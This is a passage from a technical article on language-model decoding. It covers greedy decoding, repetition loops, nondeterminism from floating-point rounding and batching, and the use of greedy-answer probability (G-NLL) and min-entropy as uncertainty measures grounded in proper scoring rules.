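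Greedy decoding also tends to work better for exact, structured output, because one unsuitable token can spoil it. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether tree-structured expressions stay intact when converted to model-written text and back. Microsoft's Phi-4 succeeded in 35.7% of cases with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at a temperature of 1. For expressions nested five levels deep, success fell from 34.6% with greedy decoding to 12.7% at a temperature of 1. For expressions two levels deep, it stayed between 53% and 63% at all temperatures. This makes sense if each additional level gives sampling another chance to pick an unsuitable token.

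The choice of temperature can matter much less for stronger models. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build 3D objects. For Pro and Flash, quality at temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding), 0.7 and 1 differed by no more than the variation between runs. Flash Lite did best at 0.7. Greedy decoding made the two Flash models write far more reasoning before they answered, with Flash Lite using about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object.

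### Repetition loops

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, can get stuck repeating the same text under greedy decoding. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

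All the reasoning models tested looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. DeepSeek had trained both on the output of its larger model R1. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Several ordinary instruction-following models looped very little.

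Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to errors in what the models have learned. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the responses of a larger model, QwQ-32B. If it had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly, it would have looped no more often than QwQ-32B did, but it looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

Such errors can cause loops when the right next step is hard to learn. Suppose that in the training data, the right next step comes next 70% of the time and a return to the start comes next 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start is easy to learn, so its probability stays at 0.3. Greedy decoding then returns to the start every time, even though the five ways of moving on have a combined probability of 0.7.

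Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model trained to find its way through a graph with five branches. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, less than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. Sampling stopped the loops but did not teach the model which branch was right. When the training data included visits to wrong branches, sampling at a temperature of 1 succeeded in about 72% of cases, with responses 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

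Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version, each visit in the training data took one of the five branches at random. The model learned slightly uneven probabilities and tended to favour the same branches each time it returned. Greedy decoding turned this preference into a fixed choice and succeeded in 44% of cases, while sampling succeeded in about 99%. When the training data favoured branches not yet tried, greedy decoding succeeded every time.

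Once a model enters a repetition loop, the probability of another repetition rises with the number of earlier ones, according to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025). Greedy decoding therefore usually stays in the loop until it reaches the length limit.

As a model repeats a loop, the tokens become almost certain, so each one adds very little to the NLL. A response can therefore repeat itself for thousands of tokens without ever reaching an answer and still have a high average probability per token. A program that scores reasoning models should check for loops separately.

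### What developers recommend

Developers of reasoning models mostly advise against greedy decoding. Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode because it can cause worse results and endless repetition. It recommends a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode and 0.7 with thinking switched off. DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 models, also to prevent endless repetition.

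Some developers recommend higher temperatures for newer models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse results, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting. Together AI, which hosts open models, reports that DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for V4 Pro.

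In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on Qwen's repository, PhilippeEiffel points out that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has two sections with different settings. One section recommends a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks with thinking switched off, together with a penalty on tokens that have already appeared.

These recommendations complicate the use of G-NLL, the NLL of the greedy answer. Computing it requires greedy decoding, which the model's developer advises against. If the model runs with the recommended settings instead, the NLL is that of a sampled answer, which may be much less probable than the most probable one.

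### Going greedy only at uncertain steps

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule called Greedy-Threshold, which combines greedy decoding with sampling. If the most probable token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3, the program takes that token. Otherwise, it samples as usual.

Many decoding methods allow more variety when the model is uncertain, assuming that several continuations are good. Li and colleagues argue that in reasoning tasks, low confidence more often means that the model can't identify a good continuation. In one test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled only at steps where the top token's probability fell within a chosen range and used greedy decoding elsewhere. Sampling only at the least confident steps did not improve majority voting and added few new answers. Sampling at steps with a top probability between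 0.3 and 0.6 helped most.

The table shows the effect of Greedy-Threshold on GSM8K with majority voting over 32 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Accuracy without Greedy-Threshold | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 38.6% | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 73.1% | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 81.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.5% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | −0.2 |

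The two smallest models gained about two points, and the larger ones hardly changed. Larger models are rarely that uncertain, so the rule applies less often, and their accuracy on GSM8K is already high, which leaves little room for improvement.

A larger model, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, did benefit on harder problems. Its share of correct answers rose from 48.7% to 55.2% on AIME 2024 and from 56.1% to 59.9% on AIME 2025. Majority voting over 32 answers improved much less, staying at 92.6% on AIME 2024 and rising from 90.0% to 91.1% on AIME 2025.

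Lowering the temperature achieves much of the same effect. At a temperature of 0.6, without Greedy-Threshold, the smallest Qwen model scored 46.9% on GSM8K and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.9%. Both scores are higher than those with Greedy-Threshold at a temperature of 1. Adding Greedy-Threshold at 0.6, with the threshold lowered to 0.1, raised the scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Greedy-Threshold made gains on AIME even though, in the research on loops, greedy choices at uncertain steps kept models from making progress. The results may differ because Greedy-Threshold still samples at every step where the model is more confident, so a model that starts to repeat itself has other chances to leave the loop.

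## Why can greedy decoding give different answers to the same prompt?

Greedy decoding repeats an answer only if the network computes the same probabilities each time, and often it does not. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the total. That order can change from run to run, which shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight shift can change which one is chosen, and the model then predicts the rest of the answer from different text.

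### From rounding to a different answer

Language models commonly run in BF16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

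The spacing between neighbouring values grows with the size of the numbers. For logits between 16 and 32, it is as follows.

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Spacing between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000002 |

In BF16, logits of 20.08 and 20.12 both round to 20.125, so the chosen token depends on how the software breaks ties. If adding the numbers in a different order lowers the second logit by one step, to 20.0, greedy decoding picks the first token even though its exact logit is lower.

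The order of additions changes because graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, add up the parts at the same time and combine the results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that kernels, the small programs that do this work, split the sums differently depending on the size of the input. That size depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The GPU can therefore add the numbers for the same prompt in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

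Yuan and colleagues recorded a case where this changed a word. In one run, the top two tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. In the first run, "know" was 1.133 times as probable as "have", which corresponds to a logit lead of 0.125, or one BF16 step. That lead disappeared in the second run, and greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

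After such a flip, the two answers diverge quickly. Gond and colleagues ran requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again in changing batches, generating 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs then differed again almost immediately.

Flips are rare at any single step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found them at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps for five models on mathematics and programming tasks, counting only steps before the two runs diverged. If the rate were 0.5% and steps were independent, a five-token answer would change about 2.5% of the time and a 200-token answer about 63% of the time.

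Long answers seem to be more likely to change between runs mainly because they contain more near ties. Yuan and colleagues describe small errors as accumulating over a long answer until the text changes, but Chu and colleagues found no such build-up. They compared the model's stored intermediate results with those of a reference run, and the difference stayed flat until the chosen token flipped, when it jumped at least 12-fold.

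### Rounding alone, or the batch?

A common explanation combines rounding with parallel computing. Thousands of calculations run at once, and if the program adds each result as soon as it is ready, the order of addition depends on which calculations finish first. On this account, repeating exactly the same computation could give a different result, because the order affects how the sum is rounded.

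*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this as the main cause. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, it points out that a model's usual computation contains no such first-come, first-served additions. The kernels give the same result whenever they receive the same batch, but the batch size varies with the load on the server. The analysis adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

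A control experiment supports this explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text twice on its own before running it in a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same top token. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 also produced identical error statistics, perhaps because the software used the same order of additions for all three.

Answers can also differ for reasons other than the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some software libraries add results in whatever order they arrive. A provider may also send successive requests to different GPUs. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software component that computes attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. This changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers in three model families. Repeated runs of one of the models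 with the same component differed in under 1% of answers.

### How much do the answers vary?

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows the results for a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-following model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. The accuracy column gives the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups. The length column gives the standard deviation for each problem, averaged over all problems.

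| Model | Format | Variation in accuracy (percentage points) | Variation in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BF16 | 1.71 | 211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FP16 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FP32 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the largest variation in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems. The variation in length is more striking. Repetition loops may explain part of it, since a single flip could make one run repeat itself until the limit of 32,768 tokens while another finishes normally. Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

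On the 500 MATH500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only 1.04 points between set-ups, although 99.6% of its answers differed somewhere. Verma found a similar contrast with prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computations for prompts that begin the same way. Switching it on or off changed 34% to 47% of the answers to school mathematics problems but moved average accuracy by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and others went from wrong to right.

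Larger batches do not always cause more change. Verma gave Qwen3-8B one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and as one of 128 different prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the experiment five times, all the answers were the same. The first result shows that batching can change a greedy answer, but not how often this happens.

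Studies that directly measured the effect of batch size have reached different results. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend, but their results depended strongly on the exact combination of text length and batch size. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of all steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size changed anything, so a developer who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the system was fully repeatable.

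### Training a model to avoid near ties

Since flips need near ties, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model that has fewer of them. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, m is the desired margin between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. It applies to the model's top two tokens, whether or not either is correct, because repeatability depends only on how far the first leads the second. The margin m is set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts caused by batching.

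A half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way had 128 flips, compared with 197 for one given ordinary training on the same school mathematics problems. The share of answers that changed in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips.

The remaining flips had the same median gap as before, 0.125. Training had made near ties rarer but had not changed the rounding errors. The benefit disappeared on programming tasks, which were not part of the training. Training for larger margins can therefore reduce the problem on the kinds of tasks it includes, but it can't guarantee a repeatable answer, and no one has yet shown that it works for large models.

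### How to get repeatable answers, and what it costs

Fixing the random seed does not make the answers match, because greedy decoding draws no random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note more broadly in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed usually cannot remove variation that arises inside a provider's servers.

Running the model in FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely matter. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in 32,640 steps with BF16, 45 with FP16 and none with FP32. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as repeatable, but it still uses the slower FP32 arithmetic.

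Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines released with its analysis, keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. The results still contain rounding errors, but the errors are the same each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang uses these kernels. Gond and colleagues found that the batch-invariant kernel for multiplying matrices was 63% slower than the standard one. They also found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because all 11 had to use the slower kernels.

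Several newer methods avoid slowing down every step. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, recheck the tokens in blocks of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if they find a difference. Chu and colleagues recheck only the steps where the top two logits are close. For Llama-3.1-8B, they rechecked 18.6% of steps, which added less than half the delay of rechecking every token. For a distilled reasoning model, close logits were more common, and they had to recheck 49.5% of steps. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size of the batches that reach the standard kernels, and reports 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant kernels.

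*Vosti* (2026) points out that kernels alone cannot guarantee the same answer. The program that schedules requests and the cache that stores earlier computations must also give the kernels the same input each time.

### What happens to the sequence probability?

If rounding doesn't change any of the chosen tokens, it changes the sequence probability only slightly. When the chosen token's logit rises by a small amount δ and the other logits don't change, the token's log-probability rises by about (1 − p)δ, where p is its probability. A logit increase of 0.125 raises the log-probability by about 0.06 if p is 0.5, but by only about 0.001 if p is 0.99. Nearly all of the change in the sequence's log-probability therefore comes from uncertain tokens.

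The measurements fit this pattern. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 50 times with four models on four types of GPU. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. Yuan and colleagues found that the top token's probability had an average standard deviation of roughly 0.003 to 0.006 in BF16 and less than 0.001 in FP16.

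Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and rounding shifts each token's NLL by 0.06 up or down at random. The answer's total NLL is about 14, and rounding would typically move it by about 0.27 (0.06 × √20). This shift could reorder two answers with nearly equal scores, but it would have little effect on a ranking of many questions.

Commercial services show the same variation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The log-probabilities for the first token of the reply fluctuated around stable averages. The researchers therefore average the log-probabilities from several requests when they check whether a provider has changed its model.

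When a token flips, the sequence probability can change sharply. In the Canberra example, suppose the first-token probabilities of "The" and "Canberra" were both 0.45 instead of 0.5 and 0.4. A tiny shift in either would then decide whether the model answers "The capital is Canberra", with a probability of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, or "Canberra", with a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The NLL would be 1.31 in one run and 0.90 in the other, although both answers are right. Almost all the difference comes from the tokens after the first, because the two first tokens are about equally probable.

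### Do flips gather in improbable answers?

Answers that change between runs probably tend to have lower sequence probabilities, because a near tie limits how probable an answer can be. If two tokens are tied for first place, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so the whole answer can't either. In the ordinarily trained model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, the largest logit gap between the top two tokens at which a flip occurred was 0.5. At that gap, the leading token has a probability of at most 0.62, so an answer with a sequence probability of 0.9 can't contain a step with a gap that small.

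This limit may not hold for every model. For four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, the token from the other run was always among the top three. For the fifth, a distilled reasoning model, it was outside the top 50 in about 10% of flips, which a near tie cannot explain.

A low sequence probability does not mean an answer is likely to change between runs. A 20-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.7 is very improbable as a whole. But if the runner-up has a probability of 0.1 at every step, the gap between the top two logits is about 1.9, far too large for a typical rounding error to reverse.

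Results by difficulty offer some indirect evidence that answers change more often when the model is less confident. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP16 on programming problems, and its answers differed between set-ups for 16% of the easy problems, 35% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. This may be because the model is less confident on harder problems, or because its answers to them are longer and so have more chances to change. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues compared the sequence probabilities of answers that changed with those of answers that stayed the same. A direct test would need to do this for answers of similar length.

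## Why can the probability of one answer serve as a measure of uncertainty?

If the right answer were drawn at random from the model's own distribution, the model's most likely answer would be wrong with a probability of one minus the probability the model gives it. Aichberger and colleagues use this reasoning to justify sequence probability as a measure of uncertainty.

Researchers were already using the measure without a justification. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty measures for language models, includes it as maximum sequence probability (MSP). The library computes MSP as one minus the probability of the generated answer and treats it as a baseline, a simple method against which others are compared. MSP needs little computation and no training data. In the library's tests with one 7-billion-parameter model, MSP ranked answers about as well as an entropy estimate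 that requires sampling many answers.

The derivation, which Aichberger and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, requires scoring the mode, which is the model's most probable answer, rather than any answer the model produces. The formula does not divide by the answer's length.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. In this section, a score is a loss, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign. They call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

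Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The table shows the expected score for four possible announcements under three rules. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for what happened. The zero-one score is 0 if the outcome with the higher announced probability happened and 1 if not. The linear score is one minus the probability announced for what happened.

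| Announced chance of rain | Logarithmic | Zero-one | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, because only honestly announcing 0.7 gives the lowest value. The linear score is improper, because the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because announcing any other probability above 0.5 gives the same lowest value as honestly announcing 0.7.

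### Splitting the expected score

To apply scoring rules to a language model, Aichberger and colleagues assume that there is a true model with the same architecture but unknown parameters. Many models could be the true one, and each candidate is weighted by how well it fits the training data. The given model draws an answer y from its distribution p, and each candidate, with distribution q, gets a score S(q, y) for how well it predicted y. The total uncertainty is the average score over answers and candidates.

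Adding and subtracting the score of the given model itself splits this average into two terms:

E_q E_y[S(q, y)] = E_y[S(p, y)] + E_q E_y[S(q, y) − S(p, y)]

The entropy term, E_y[S(p, y)], is the model's expected score for predicting its own answers. It is above zero if the model could give several different answers. The remaining term, the divergence term, measures how much worse the candidates predict those answers. It is never negative because the answers come from p, and under a proper rule no candidate has a better expected score than p.

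Aichberger and colleagues identify the entropy term with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and the divergence term with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Estimating the divergence term would require comparing many versions of a model with billions of parameters, so they follow earlier work and keep only the entropy term. The formula for the entropy term depends on the scoring rule.

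### The logarithmic score gives predictive entropy

With the logarithmic score, S(p, y) is the NLL of the answer, and the entropy term is the average NLL over all possible answers:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

This is the predictive entropy. For the five answers in the Canberra example, it is

0.30 × 1.20 + 0.20 × 1.61 + 0.36 × 1.02 + 0.04 × 3.22 + 0.10 × 2.30 = 1.41

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. (Semantic entropy uses the same formula but first groups answers with the same meaning.)

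For a real model, researchers sample some answers and average their NLLs. In the Canberra example, the NLL of a random answer has a standard deviation of about 0.53, so an average over ten samples typically differs from the true value by about 0.17.

A single answer is not enough to compute the entropy of whole answers, even with the full list of token probabilities at each step. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this entropy is a sum over steps, where each step's contribution is an average over all the partial answers the model might have written by then. In the example, the entropy is 0.94 at the first step, 0.67 after "The" and 0.33 after "Canberra". Weighting the last two by the probabilities of "The" and "Canberra" gives 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.33, or about 1.41. Adding the values along the greedy path alone gives 1.62.

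### The zero-one score gives MSP and G-NLL

With the zero-one score, S(p, y) is 0 if y is the mode of p and 1 if it is any other answer. The model produces its mode, y\*, with probability p(y\* | x), so the entropy term is

1 − p(y\* | x)

This is the MSP score from the software library if the generated answer is the mode. In the Canberra example, it is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

To calculate the divergence term in this example, suppose half the candidates, by weight, have the mode "Canberra" and the other half have the mode "Sydney". The given model produces "Sydney" 10% of the time, so the second half has an expected score of 0.90. The total uncertainty is then 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.77, of which 0.64 is the entropy term and 0.13 is the divergence term.

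Aichberger and colleagues next replace 1 − p(y\* | x) with −log p(y\* | x), the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the most likely answer. Both rise as the probability falls, so they rank questions in the same order. The logarithm avoids a rounding problem with very small probabilities. In double precision, 1 − 10⁻²⁰ and 1 − 10⁻³⁰ both round to 1, while the corresponding NLLs are about 46 and 69.

The last step makes the measure cheap. The NLL of the mode is

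−max_y Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the maximum runs over all complete answers. Moving the maximum inside the sum gives

G-NLL = −Σₜ max_v log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where v runs over the vocabulary and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens chosen at earlier steps. This is the NLL of the greedy answer. Normally, a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of a sum. Here it can be smaller, because each choice determines which tokens are probable later. In the example, the log-probabilities add up to −1.20 on the greedy path and −1.02 on the best path.

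| Measure | Calculation | Value in the Canberra example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | average NLL of all answers | 1.41 |
| One minus the mode's probability | 1 − 0.36 | 0.64 |
| NLL of the mode | −log 0.36 | 1.02 |
| G-NLL | −log 0.30 | 1.20 |

### Min-entropy

The NLL of the mode has an older name in information theory, min-entropy. It belongs to a family called the Rényi entropies, which have an adjustable order α:

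H_α = log(Σ p(y | x)^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. Larger values of α give more weight to the most probable answers, and as α goes to infinity, the result depends only on the single most probable answer. In the Canberra example, the value falls from 1.41 at α = 1 to 1.30 at α = 2, 1.12 at α = 10 and 1.02 in the limit.

Min-entropy, the NLL of the mode, can never exceed entropy, because it is the lowest NLL of any answer and entropy is the average. Entropy must therefore be high when min-entropy is high, but it can also be high when min-entropy is low. If a model splits its probability equally between two answers, min-entropy and entropy are both 0.69. If it instead gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest equally among 50 others, min-entropy is still 0.69, but entropy rises to 2.65.

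The top answer's probability is enough for someone who will act on that answer, because the chance of error is 50% in both cases if the model's probabilities are right. To know how many alternatives to consider, they would need the entropy.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that a single answer can hide plausible rivals. They asked Google's Gemma-7B which country has the longest coastline. Its top answer was "Russia", with a probability of 0.147, just ahead of the correct "Canada", with 0.136. They propose a lower bound on entropy that uses the K most probable answers:

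H ≥ −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of these answers in descending order, and the sum runs over all K. With K = 1, the bound is the min-entropy. In the Canberra example, the bound rises from 1.02 with one answer to 1.14 with two and 1.28 with three, and reaches the full entropy of 1.41 with all five.

The proof requires K different answers, but the calculations in the paper sometimes count the same answer more than once. In an example about the sixth US president, the calculation counts "John Quincy Adams" three times with a probability of 0.455. This gives a score of 0.40, although the top answer alone gives 0.79 and adding answers should only raise the bound. Counting each answer once gives 1.36. The published score is therefore not always the entropy bound described in the proof.

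### How many samples each measure needs

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the NLL of the mode is easier to estimate than predictive entropy. They prove a theorem about estimating both from N sampled answers, using the lowest NLL in the sample for the mode and the average NLL for entropy.

Call an answer near-best if its NLL is within ε of the mode's, and let P be the total probability of all near-best answers. A single draw misses them with probability 1 − P, and N draws all miss them with probability (1 − P)ᴺ. To keep this chance of failure at or below δ, it is enough to draw

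N ≥ log(1/δ) / P

samples. If near-best answers hold 0.3 of the probability and a 5% chance of failure is acceptable, this gives 3.00 / 0.3, or 10 samples. The formula is slightly cautious. Nine samples are already enough, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04.

For entropy, the theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far an average of random values can stray. If all log-probabilities lie between a and b, and the samples come from the model's unchanged distribution, it is enough to draw

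N ≥ (b − a)² log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. In the Canberra example, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 223 samples for the entropy and 5 for the mode.

The actual difference is smaller, because both of these sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution with the given range. For the distribution in the example, a normal approximation gives about 28 samples for the entropy, and 3 are enough for the mode. Estimating the mode's NLL still takes fewer samples here, but by a factor of about 9 instead of 45.

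Estimating the entropy can also take fewer samples than finding the mode. Suppose the mode has a probability of 0.001 and 999,000 other answers have a probability of one in a million each. With ε = 1, only the mode is near-best, and the theorem requires almost 3,000 samples to find it. The corresponding number for the entropy is 88, though a single sample nearly always gives an almost exact estimate. The rare empty translations that Eikema and Aziz found were a similar case. Searching for the mode by sampling works well only when near-best answers have a substantial share of the total probability, as they may for short factual questions.

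Lowering the temperature makes the mode easier to find but entropy harder to estimate. Probable answers appear more often at a lower temperature. The lowest NLL in the sample needs no correction for this, but the entropy estimate does. At a temperature of 0.5, "Canberra, Australia" appears in about 0.5% of samples instead of 4%, so each appearance must be given a weight of 8.6. The number of samples in the theorem grows with the square of the largest weight.

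### From the mode to the greedy answer

The theorem does not show that greedy decoding finds a near-best answer. Suppose a first token with a probability of 0.51 leads to 1,000 equally likely endings, while another with 0.49 leads to only one. The greedy answer has an NLL of 7.58, and the mode has an NLL of 0.71. Five random samples would include the mode more than 96% of the time, but greedy decoding would always miss it. The case for greedy decoding therefore depends on experiments, including the synthetic study, in which it usually came close to the mode.

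In the same example the entropy is 4.22, well below the G-NLL of 7.58, so G-NLL, unlike min-entropy, is not a lower bound on entropy. A high G-NLL can mean that the model is uncertain or that greedy decoding missed a more likely answer.

G-NLL can overestimate the NLL of the mode but never underestimate it. Whether an overestimate is an error depends on what the score is for. Nguyen and colleagues note that some researchers distinguish between uncertainty about a prompt and confidence in a single response. Uncertainty about a prompt should be measured with the mode's probability, so G-NLL is too high whenever greedy decoding misses the mode. For confidence in a response, the right measure is the probability of that response, even if it isn't the mode. If a program returns "The capital is Canberra" instead of the mode, its expected zero-one loss is 0.70, not 0.64.

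### Is the zero-one score the right choice?

Scoring-rule theory allows many measures besides these two. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function of the forecast and has its own entropy and divergence. The Brier score, another common choice, gives one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.73 in the Canberra example. The mode's probability is therefore a legitimate measure, but the derivation doesn't establish that it is the best one for a given task, which would need a further argument.

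*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) argues that in selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, the scoring rule behind the uncertainty measure should match the task's loss. This is because withholding the answers with the highest expected loss first gives the lowest average loss on the rest. An experiment with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, confirmed this, and matching mattered most when the task used the zero-one loss, which counts errors. Tests of language models usually label answers right or wrong, which favours the zero-one score. The match is imperfect because these labels mostly accept different wordings of the same answer.

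Because the zero-one score is not strictly proper, its divergence term can be zero even when the candidates assign different probabilities. If a candidate gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and the model gives it 0.36, "Canberra" is still the most probable answer under both, so the candidate adds nothing to the divergence term. This is harmless if only the top answer matters, but less so if the goal is to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers on one set of pictures and tested whether the divergence term could identify pictures from another. The AUROC was 0.86 with the logarithmic score and 0.76 with the zero-one score. When they used the divergence term to choose which examples to label next for training, the zero-one score did best.

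### Doubt about the model itself

The result on selective prediction also counts against G-NLL, because questions should be ranked by total uncertainty, which includes the divergence term. Suppose a model gives its top answer to question A a probability of 0.60 and its top answer to question B a probability of 0.55. All candidate models agree with the top answer to B. For A, half of them, by weight, prefer a different answer, to which the model gives a probability of 0.10. The total uncertainty is then 0.65 for A and 0.45 for B, but ranking by the probability of the top answer alone would make A the safer question.

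The entropy term is also unreliable when the model is wrong. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses the true distribution of outcomes, rather than the model's own, to split a model's expected loss into the Bayes risk, which even a perfect model would have, and an excess caused by the model's errors. The entropy of the model's own distribution equals the Bayes risk if the model is correct, but it can be far too low if the model is confidently wrong. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 as the capital of Australia, the entropy term is 0.01, and only the missing divergence term could reveal the error. Even the divergence term would miss it if all the candidate models had learned the same mistake. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, especially when the training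 data are consistent but inaccurate.

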